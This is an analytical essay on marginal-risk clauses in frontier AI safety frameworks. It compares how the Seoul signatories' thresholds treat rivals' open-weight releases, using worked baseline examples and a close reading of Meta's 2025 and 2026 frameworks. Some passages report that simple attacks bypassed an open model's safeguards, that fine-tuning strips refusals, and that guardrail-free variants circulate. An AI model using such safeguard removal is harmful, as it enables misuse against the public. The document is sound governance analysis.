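# Marginal-risk clauses in AI safety frameworks and the release of model weights

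## The Seoul commitments, open weights and the idea of marginal risk

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for, the safeguards those capabilities trigger, and when they will hold a model back. Twenty companies promised to write one under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments secured around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Several of the resulting frameworks contain a marginal-risk clause, under which the developer judges a model by the risk it adds to that of existing tools and models, or lowers its safeguards once a competitor has released something comparable without them. These clauses matter most for open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's trained parameters (its weights) so that anyone can run and modify it, because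 the developer cannot undo the release.

A case from 2026 shows the difficulty. In the spring the American developer Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. The aim was to let them find flaws in critical software before attackers had similar tools. The head start lasted about five months at most. In September *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic publication, reported that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released an open-weight model with strong capabilities of the same kind. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models.

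Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so an outside measurement is useful. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for any openly available model, though behind the leading models. It is fair to call the two models "similar" but not "equal".

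Both companies had signed at Seoul. Suppose another signatory now finishes a model about as strong as GLM-5.3, and its own tests show that the model exceeds the threshold it set for cyberattacks. It can keep the weights private, at some commercial cost, while attackers download GLM-5.3 anyway. Or it can publish them, arguing that the capability is already available, and so release a model that is too dangerous by its own standard.

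### What the companies promised

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), published on 21 May, lists the first sixteen signatories: the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI; Cohere of Canada; Mistral AI of France; Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi; and Zhipu of China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025). DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese publisher of open weights at the time, is not on the list, but in December 2024 it joined sixteen other Chinese companies in a domestic pledge that Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers considered strongly similar to the Seoul commitments.

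In AGORA's archive copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), paragraph II commits each company to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to check how close its models come to them. Paragraph III covers the mitigations meant to keep risk within those limits. Under paragraph IV, a company continues to develop or deploy a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep risk below the threshold.

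The promise is firmly worded, but almost all the terms around it are loose. It is voluntary, and each company sets its own threshold, with input from "trusted actors" and from its home government "as appropriate". The company may define that threshold by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting of deployment or some other factor. Outsiders should be able to tell what would count as a breach, since the signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess" one, but under paragraph IV the company does the assessing. It may also change its approach later if it explains the change in public. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer some way behind the frontier could argue that they do not apply to its model.

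Governments had hoped to narrow this freedom. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union set out to develop shared risk thresholds before the next meeting, in France, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. In July 2025, five months after that meeting, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) still found no common standard for when a developer should open an advanced model, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

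The Seoul text contains no separate rule for open weights. Its security provision refers to "unreleased" weights, which implies that some companies will release theirs. In the announcement, the head of the Technology Innovation Institute restated its commitment to open-sourcing its language models, and Meta's Nick Clegg pointed to the newly published Llama 3. The text also has no provision for a rival's conduct. Paragraph II concerns risks "posed by a model or system", which leaves open whether a company should count all the harm its model could do or only the harm it would add.

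By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, according to METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. Several of the companies most committed to open weights therefore had no published threshold that they could be held to.

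### How a safety framework works

The frameworks differ considerably, but their usual sequence can be reconstructed from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It begins with a capability test. The developer picks a few routes to catastrophe, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and measures how much the model would help someone pursue them. The tests range from question sets to trials of uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task that comes from using the model. The developer also has to draw out everything the model can do, because a test that falls short of this will understate the danger. Only seven of the twelve frameworks included an intention to do so.

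The developer then compares the result with a threshold. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, had a threshold for models able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and reached version 3.4 later that year, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

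A model that crosses the threshold needs two kinds of protection. Safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and access limits, keep users from accessing the dangerous capability. Weight security keeps thieves from copying the parameters and running the model without those safeguards. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires models at the "High" level to have security controls during development and safeguards before deployment. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model.

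The last step is the decision to release, restrict or stop. METR counted nine of the twelve frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development, so some signatories' frameworks left out part of what paragraph IV promises.

Open weights fit badly into this sequence. Most safeguards assume that the developer controls access to the model, and a company that must protect a model's weights from skilled thieves cannot coherently offer the same weights for download. Under an ordinary framework, a developer can publish the weights if the model tests below the threshold, or if the developer can remove the dangerous capability so thoroughly that nobody can easily restore it. A marginal-risk clause may also allow a developer to publish a model that has the capability, by discounting it because other models have it too.

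### What publishing the weights changes

A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests, watch for abuse, ban accounts, repair failed filters, or withdraw the model. It gives up all of these controls when it publishes the weights. Two documents from 2024 describe the consequences in similar terms: *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, and *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, by the US Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

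A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and anyone who holds the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. This fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model. Thousands of variants with every guardrail deliberately removed already circulate on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Özcan and colleagues cite evidence that users also weaken safety training by accident while adapting a model for harmless purposes, and that standard evaluations often fail to detect this.

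The developer also stops seeing what people do with the model, since they run it on their own machines or on rented ones. Firms that specialise in hosting open models still know which ones they serve and could cooperate on monitoring. The largest models tend to run in commercial data centres, where takedown requests are more likely to work. But a determined attacker with enough hardware can avoid both the hosting firms and the data centres.

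Copies of released weights stay in circulation, because a developer can ask a platform to remove the files but anyone who has downloaded them can pass them on. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral published over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

Closed models are also vulnerable. Users talk them out of their refusals, some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. But a company that lowers the safeguards on a hosted model because it overestimated what a rival's model could do can raise them again, whereas it cannot take back weights it published on the same misjudgement. Even Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a defence of open release by a company that practises it, starts from the premise that release is irreversible,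 and the company favours releasing in stages while defences improve.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk from all sources. Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds to a stated baseline. If R(B) is the expected harm in the baseline situation B, and R(B + m) is the expected harm once model m is added, then the absolute risk after release is R(B + m) and the marginal risk is R(B + m) − R(B).

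A limit on total risk and a limit on marginal risk can lead to different decisions, as some invented figures show. Suppose existing tools create a 3 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, and a new model would raise it to 3.1 per cent. A 1 per cent ceiling on total risk would prohibit release, although the risk was already above the ceiling without the new model. A rule that allows any increase below 0.5 percentage points would permit it. The marginal rule can also be the stricter one, since a model that raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent stays under the ceiling but breaks the marginal rule. The result also depends on the baseline, B, which could be a world without AI, the tools of some past year, or the tools anyone can download now. Some developers report on both quantities, as OpenAI did for its open-weight gpt-oss models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*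 (2025).

The case for judging open models by their marginal risk took shape in February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, asked how much such models add to the risk of misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. In their six-step method, the analyst first identifies the threat and the likely attacker, then establishes what risk exists without open models, and then what defences exist without them. The analyst next looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Of seven earlier misuse studies, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, they found six incomplete by this standard. They concluded that those studies do not by themselves prove an added risk, but not that the risk is small. When they tried the method themselves,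 they found low marginal risk for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable marginal risk for fabricated sexual images of real people. The first result depended on their stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. GLM-5.3 casts doubt on that assumption. They also said the method was not a complete guide to release decisions, since it leaves out the benefits of release, the downsides of withholding a model, and unforeseen risks.

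In July 2024 the US agency NTIA used the same idea in a report on open weights, which President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had requested. Many of the 332 public comments it received urged a marginal analysis, including those from Meta and Microsoft, which signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and less capable models, and additional to the risk from weights already in circulation. The last condition explicitly takes a rival's earlier release into account, whereas Kapoor and colleagues had mainly used closed models and pre-AI tools for comparison. But NTIA was advising a government on whether restrictions would achieve anything, and banning weights that everyone already has achieves little. A company deciding whether to publish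 faces a different question, and the agency said bluntly that releasing an unsafe open model does not become a wise choice because "other equally unsafe systems already exist". It found the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. It conceded that proof of danger might arrive only after a model with the dangerous capability had been released.

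## What a model's risk is compared with

In the formula for marginal risk, R(B + m) − R(B), the developer chooses the baseline B, and that choice alone can determine whether a rival's release makes a dangerous model publishable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), published a month after the Seoul summit, pointed out that for many risks it was unclear whether B should include current AI systems and, if so, whether it should cover the company's own models or only those of its competitors. Sixteen months later, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) compared the published frameworks in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, and found that companies were still using different baselines.

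### The possible baselines

The simplest baseline is a world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to estimate it. The analyst breaks an attack scenario into parameters, such as how many people would try and how often they would succeed, and estimates each one for attackers who have no language model. The estimates rest mainly on historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and experts review them. The analyst then adds language models to the scenario, and the resulting change in risk is the marginal risk. This works for crimes that people already commit, but less well for a loss of control over an AI system, which has no history to draw on.

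Some developers use a particular year as the baseline instead. A 2021 baseline is close to a world without AI, since ChatGPT was released in late 2022, while a 2023 baseline includes the early chatbots. Anthropic used 2023 when it assessed a model's risk before safeguards, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a June 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum is an industry body whose members then included Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A dated baseline also holds everything else about that year constant, and the Forum objects that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. For instance, if laboratory equipment became much cheaper after 2021, a comparison with the tools of 2021 would attribute part of the resulting danger to the model, while a comparison with today's world without AI would not. Neither baseline changes when a rival releases a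 model, so both count as fixed.

A developer can also compare a new model with its own previous one. Williams and colleagues give the example of the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rivals don't affect this baseline, but the developer can raise it with every release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects this baseline for open weights, calling it a "slippery slope" to justify each open release by comparison with the last.

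The remaining option is a moving baseline, which includes whatever models are available when the developer makes its assessment. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers compare open-weight releases with existing tools and proprietary models in this way, on the ground that a model adds little risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. Accessibility matters because a closed model that refuses dangerous requests gives an attacker less than its raw capability would suggest, so a fair comparison would use what the attacker can actually get from it. The gap is smaller for an open-weight rival, because attackers can train the refusals away.

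*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers an even looser baseline, made up of models that competitors have not yet released but probably will. Each company could then act recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

### A worked example

As an example with invented figures, suppose a novice attempting a harmful task succeeds 2 per cent of the time without AI, 8 per cent with the best open model available, and 11 per cent with a new model whose developer wants to publish the weights. The developer's framework allows at most 5 percentage points of uplift.

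The new model's uplift is 11 − 2 = 9 points against the fixed baseline of no AI, so the developer has to keep the weights private. It is 11 − 8 = 3 points against the moving baseline, so the developer may publish them. Both tests would have given 9 points before the rival released the open model, so the new model passes the moving-baseline test only because of that release. The open model itself would have failed the fixed-baseline test, with an uplift of 8 − 2 = 6 points.

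Comparing the new model with the developer's own previous model could also produce a pass. If the previous model gave novices a 7 per cent chance of success, the new one adds 4 points, regardless of what other developers have released.

The moving baseline is better for estimating how much a developer would reduce risk by keeping a new model private. If novices would otherwise find and use the open model, withholding the new one lowers their chance of success by 3 points, and the other 6 points are beyond the developer's control. The Frontier Model Forum makes a commercial argument that also favors a moving baseline. It says a baseline fixed at one date could handicap a developer whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards, and it doubts that companies could sustain a fixed baseline without standards that bind the whole industry or several countries.

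But if ten more models appear and each adds 3 percentage points to the best one before it, all ten pass, and the novice's chance of success ends at 41 per cent. A workshop paper by Alaga and Chen (2025), *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describes this danger in general terms. Its "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and its "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each model's added risk can look safe while the combined risk from all of them becomes unacceptable. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline applied.

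They propose modest remedies, asking developers to state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors behind a risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. In the example, the developer would have to disclose whether it had compared the 9 or the 3 with its limit. This disclosure would let outsiders see the drift but would not stop it.

The drift can be faster if a limit is written as a percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. A moving baseline is another reason to do so. Three extra percentage points are a 150 per cent increase on a success rate of 2 per cent, but only a 37.5 per cent increase on a rate of 8 per cent. A percentage limit would therefore permit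 larger absolute increases as the baseline rose, and risk could grow exponentially. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of such growth if existing models are used as the baseline, although it accepts that comparing a new language model with others can be useful for assessing a single release.

Other industries also compare new products with existing ones, but usually with the opposite effect. Williams and colleagues cite GAMAB (French initials for "globally at least as good"), a principle in European transport regulation under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The standard therefore rises with each safer train, whereas a standard based on what attackers can already do with AI drops with each more dangerous release. The brief compares this with aviation, where it is hard to imagine a company persuading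 a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

All these tests are also limited to the model as it stands at release, which matters more for open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that later fine-tuning can further weaken a model's protections. Someone might turn the 11 per cent model into a 15 per cent one a month after release. The uplift over the old open model would then be 7 points, above the limit even on the moving baseline, and the developer could no longer withdraw the weights.

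### Fixed baselines in the frameworks

Under a safety framework, a developer may use a comparison when choosing which risks to track, when deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, or when judging whether safeguards have made a dangerous model acceptable to deploy. The Frontier Model Forum separates the threshold decision from the later judgement about safeguards. If the developer considers a rival's model at the threshold, it may conclude that its own model never became dangerous enough to need special safeguards. If it considers the rival's model only at the later stage, it has already acknowledged the danger and must decide how much protection to keep.

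OpenAI's capability thresholds include the clearest fixed baseline. Under version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), a model reaches the High level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to "tools available in 2021". The developer in the example would have to use the 9-point figure under this threshold. The thresholds for AI self-improvement also use a dated baseline. A model reaches High if its effect, relative to OpenAI researchers' 2024 baseline, equals giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

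The cybersecurity threshold has no date. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. A developer who wanted to avoid that classification could argue that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had already removed the bottleneck, so the next model removes nothing. That reading would be strained, because the rest of the definition describes what the model can do regardless of what others can do. OpenAI used similar terms when it placed its Astra model at the Critical level, one step above High, on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model was placed there because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

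OpenAI also uses a comparison when it chooses which capabilities to track. One of its five criteria is that the harm be "net new", meaning that people cannot currently cause it at the same scale or cost, or with the same kind of attacker, using existing tools and no frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as its example. The criterion excludes rivals' leading models from the comparison. It is less clear whether it also excludes older open models that have fallen behind the frontier, but the 2021 date suggests that it does.

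OpenAI and Meta use "net new" with opposite baselines, although OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria. OpenAI's baseline excludes other frontier models, while the Frontier Model Forum describes Meta's as including them among the existing tools.

OpenAI kept the 2021 baseline in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it published on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework sorts models into three tiers for every risk it covers except harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The definition of tier 2 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons repeats the 2021 wording. CBRN tier 1 includes models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", and the lowest cyber tier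 includes help equivalent to "publicly available resources". Neither phrase has a date, so both could come to include open models. For biological weapons this would probably matter little, because a model that meets the dated definition of tier 2 belongs there whatever else is available.

The newer document also uses a different test for which risks it covers. It includes foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, such as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

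OpenAI called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach when it published the second document, and was still applying the framework in September. But Constantin (2026) had reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework, so the 2021 baseline may not last.

Google DeepMind chose a baseline without AI for at least one of its thresholds. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 of the company's framework in September 2025. In that version, a model reaches the first CBRN level if the help it gives attackers would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. METR quotes the comparison as a "baseline without generative AI".

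A rival's release can still matter to a company that uses these fixed thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had separate provisions for reconsidering safeguards or security in light of what other developers do.

### Baselines that include current tools

The baseline in Microsoft's framework of February 2025 changes over time. After testing a model's capabilities, Microsoft makes a "holistic risk assessment", in which it considers the model's uplift beyond currently available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". The result helps determine whether the model has a dangerous capability and at what level, so a rival's open release can affect the classification before Microsoft considers safeguards.

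It is hard to judge how much the comparison can affect Microsoft's assessment of a model's risk. Microsoft promises to "consider" the comparison alongside system-level mitigations and social factors, but not to subtract what other models can do. Its high CBRN level refers to "meaningful uplift" without giving a number. In the worked example, Microsoft would consider the 3 points, but its framework would not determine whether 3 is few enough.

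Amazon's framework, also from February 2025, is ambiguous. Its thresholds for CBRN weapons and offensive cyber operations both concern material uplift beyond "publicly available research or existing tools". A downloadable language model would ordinarily count as an existing tool, but the only tool Amazon names is internet search, which suggests a comparison with what people could do before chatbots. Williams and colleagues say only that Amazon's phrase might include other models. The invented model's uplift is 3 points if it does and 9 if it doesn't.

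Even internet search is no longer a stable baseline. Many uplift studies compare people who use a model with people who search the web, but search engines now answer many queries with a language model. If a developer repeats such a study every year without controlling for this, its control group will get better at the task, and people using the model will have to perform better to reach the same uplift threshold.

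### Signatories without a comparison

G42's thresholds are absolute in form. Its biological threshold, as METR quoted it in December 2025, applies to a model that could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or help design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. Such a model from G42 would cross the threshold even if ten others could already do the same. Magic's biological threshold is likewise defined without comparison to other models. Magic and xAI also rely heavily on benchmark scores, which don't change when a rival releases a better model.

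According to METR, the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had no capability thresholds. They therefore had no threshold that a rival's release could shift, or that would stop the companies from publishing weights. Cohere's framework focuses on particular harms, such as malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. Nvidia's covers cyber offence and CBRN weapons, and assigns each model a risk category based on its capabilities, intended use and autonomy.

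According to METR, Zhipu had no framework, so it had no published baseline. Other companies can still include its model in their baselines. Under Microsoft's wording, GLM-5.3 would be one of the open-weight models to consider in a cyber assessment for as long as it remained available.

The table sorts these texts by the wording of their thresholds. It leaves out Meta's thresholds and any separate provisions on rivals' conduct.

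| Developer and text | Wording | Baseline | Could a rival's open release change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons, April 2025 and May 2026 | "tools available in 2021" | Fixed | No |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks, April 2025 and May 2026 | "existing bottlenecks" | None named | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN, September 2025 | "baseline without generative AI" | Fixed | No |
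| Microsoft, February 2025 | "currently available open-weights models" | Moving | Yes |
| Amazon, CBRN and cyberattacks, February 2025 | "publicly available research or existing tools" | Unclear | Yes, if a model counts as a tool |
| G42, biological weapons, as of December 2025 | Capability described without comparison | None | No |
| Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, as of December 2025 | No capability threshold | None | No threshold to change |
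| Zhipu, Mistral, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, on METR's list | No framework | None | No threshold to change |

Williams and colleagues counted more frameworks that take rivals into account, at least six of the thirteen that existed in October 2025: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. One of the thirteen organisations, Shanghai AI Lab, had not signed at Seoul, so among signatories the figure was at least six of twelve. But the count combines two practices. Microsoft and Meta considered other developers' models when assessing how dangerous their own model was, and Amazon may have done so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used fixed baselines for at least some of their assessments and dealt with rivals mainly in separate provisions.

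The count is also over a year old. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having published or updated fuller frameworks. Four of those five were among GovAI's six. The Institute still found that the new frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. Without a threshold, the developer decides how much uplift is too much, even when the baseline is clearly stated.

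## Thresholds that depend on a model being the only source: Meta

Meta's first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), made its highest threshold depend on whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Meta published it on 3 February 2025 and replaced it fourteen months later with a version that uses a different test. Under the first version, a rival's release could have allowed Meta to publish the weights of a very dangerous model. The second version rules out most of the ways this could happen, but a rival's model can still affect how Meta measures danger.

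### The 2025 thresholds

Meta began with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons to unskilled attackers, then described threat scenarios that could lead to each one. In one cyber scenario, an AI system breaks into a fully patched, well-defended company network without human help.

Meta then assigned each model to one of three levels. A model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out at least one scenario and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. Meta would stop developing such a model. A high-risk model gave significant uplift towards a scenario but did not enable anyone to carry it out. Meta would not release it, and would try to reduce its risk to moderate. A moderate model gave no significant uplift, and Meta could release it.

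The appendix defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and called a model critical if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". To apply this test, an assessor imagines that only this model is missing and every other tool still exists.

Suppose Meta had finished the only model that could break into such a network on its own. If Meta could not mitigate the risk, the model would have been critical. Now suppose a rival had published the weights of an equally capable model a week earlier. Attackers could use the rival's model, so the scenario would occur without Meta's, and Meta's model would not be critical. If the rival applied the same test after both models were released, its model would not be critical either, because attackers could use Meta's.

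Meta's model would then have to fit one of the lower levels, but it doesn't fit the high level neatly, because that level covered models that do not enable a scenario at all. Meta's model does enable one, though not uniquely. Suppose Meta had ignored this gap and classified the model by uplift, which the framework used to define both lower levels. Meta described uplift studies as comparisons with a control group that has "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". A control group with the rival's model would do about as well as people with Meta's, so the study would find little uplift. The model would count as moderate, and Meta could publish the weights.

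Meta might not have needed to assess the model at all, because the rival's release could also have put it outside the framework's scope. The introduction covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, as the Seoul commitments do, but the appendix covered only models that "exceed" them. A model as good as the rival's was therefore not frontier AI under the appendix, and a model slightly behind it was out of scope under either wording, however dangerous it was. The rival's release could have had this effect even if attackers could not download the weights, because closed models also count among the most advanced.

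A rival's release could have shortened the list of outcomes too. Meta included an outcome only if it was "net new" compared with existing tools. It expected to remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria, and an attack that the rival's model already made possible was arguably no longer new. Two smaller provisions worked in the same direction:

- The cyber scenarios described attacks that cost significantly less than the same service on the black market, or that took little time. An open model that drove down black-market prices would have made the cost condition harder for the next model to meet.
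- Meta's choice of safeguards took into account those on existing models of the same class, so weak protection elsewhere could have influenced its own.

Meta could have read its framework differently. The company considered the science of evaluation too weak for fixed measures of uplift, and left the final assessment to senior decision-makers. Williams and colleagues regard marginal risk as a core part of the framework, but find it unclear how Meta applied the test of "this particular model".

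Critics noticed the wording within days. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release. But it asked whether a model still "uniquely" enables an attack if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. It also criticised Meta for covering only misuse risks, and for requiring a model to have every capability a scenario needs. A model that helped with only one important step would not meet the threshold.

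The last objection is fair for the critical level but overstated for the framework as a whole, because the high level covered significant help with key tasks. However, Meta's first round of tests looked for the full set of capabilities, so a model that lacked some of them might never have reached the closer study that would have measured its uplift.

### The 2026 revision

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is version 2 of the same policy. Meta announced it a day later, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), as a "significantly updated and more rigorous version". It is more rigorous about which models cross a threshold but less strict about what happens when they do.

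| Provision | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that "match or exceed" (introduction) or "exceed" (appendix) the most advanced | Those likely to surpass Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones in a risk domain; those likely to be at least as advanced as a model Meta has found dangerous; those trained with at least 10^26 operations |
| Critical level | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
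| High level | Significant uplift, without enabling a scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Measure at the critical level | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Measure at the high level | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| "Net new" outcome | Impossible with existing tools and resources | Impossible with existing tools and resources, "but without access to general-purpose AI" |
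| Comparison in the cyber scenarios | Black-market prices, or a short time | Cost or time "absent Frontier AI capabilities" |
| Control group in uplift studies | Has existing AI models | Has existing AI models |

In the change log, Meta describes "substantially contribute to" as the primary standard, in place of "uniquely enable". A model substantially contributes if it is "a material factor" in an outcome. If attackers used Meta's model to break into a network, it would be a material factor even if a rival's model would have worked equally well.

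American tort law has a similar pair of tests. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. That test fails when two people separately start fires that merge and destroy a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, because each person can argue that the other's fire would have done so anyway. Courts can then ask whether each fire was a substantial factor in the house's destruction.

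One half of the critical threshold still uses "uniquely enable", but the sentence about "this particular model" is gone. A rival's release could still move Meta's model from critical to high by making it no longer unique. The model would stay at high, because deploying it could still substantially contribute to an attack. At both levels, Meta may deploy a model only after validated mitigations reduce its risk to moderate or lower. The rival's release could therefore make it easier for Meta to continue development, but would not change the condition for publishing the weights.

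A rival's more advanced model can no longer easily take a Meta model out of scope either. A new Meta model counts as frontier AI if it is likely to beat Meta's earlier models in any risk domain, even when competitors are far ahead. It also counts if it is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has found could substantially contribute to a scenario without mitigations. This second condition is not limited to models Meta built, so on a literal reading, a dangerous rival model that Meta had tested could bring Meta's next model into the framework.

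The change at the high level is smaller than the new names for the measures suggest, because in 2025 Meta already planned to mitigate high-risk models down to moderate, the level at which it could release them. The critical level changed more. Under the first version, if no other barrier stood between the model and catastrophe, Meta had to pause development, investigate, and identify adequate mitigations before continuing. The new table allows development "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. The accompanying text is stricter, since it requires complete risk assessments and validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Development still has a stopping point, though it may or may not be the one the Seoul pledge requires.

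Version 2 also deals with the Center for AI Policy's other complaints. It adds loss of control as a risk domain and lets the automation of a single step count against a model if that step is currently a bottleneck for attackers.

### Where other models still count

No provision in version 2 requires Meta to discount a danger because another model already poses it. The baseline in the cyber scenarios appears to exclude rivals' models, since it is what attackers could do without frontier AI. But the appendix defines "Frontier AI" as a model "that we are developing for deployment". Read literally, that definition would exclude only Meta's new models from the baseline and keep everyone else's. Meta probably did not intend this, because its test for net-new outcomes excludes all general-purpose AI.

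Even on the natural reading, the baseline may change over time. An open model that was at the frontier in 2025 is an ordinary tool a few years later, so an ecosystem without frontier AI could still include it. The net-new test avoids this problem by using the phrase "general-purpose AI".

The chemical and biological scenarios contain no comparison with other models. One, for example, concerns small groups with low or moderate skill who gain enough scientific ability to complete complex chemical or biological work. But measuring whether Meta's model could contribute to this can still involve a comparison. Meta kept its old definition of uplift studies, in which the control group has access to existing AI models, and the framework's introduction still defines the weaponization thresholds by level of uplift.

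In the invented example used earlier to compare baselines, the new model adds 9 points to what a novice could do without AI, but an uplift study of the kind Meta describes would find only 3 points if its control group used the best open model. Meta could measure the full 9 points by adding a second control group without AI, but its framework does not require one. The framework also does not specify whether the control group should have a hosted chatbot that refuses dangerous requests or an open model with its refusals removed, a choice that could change the result considerably.

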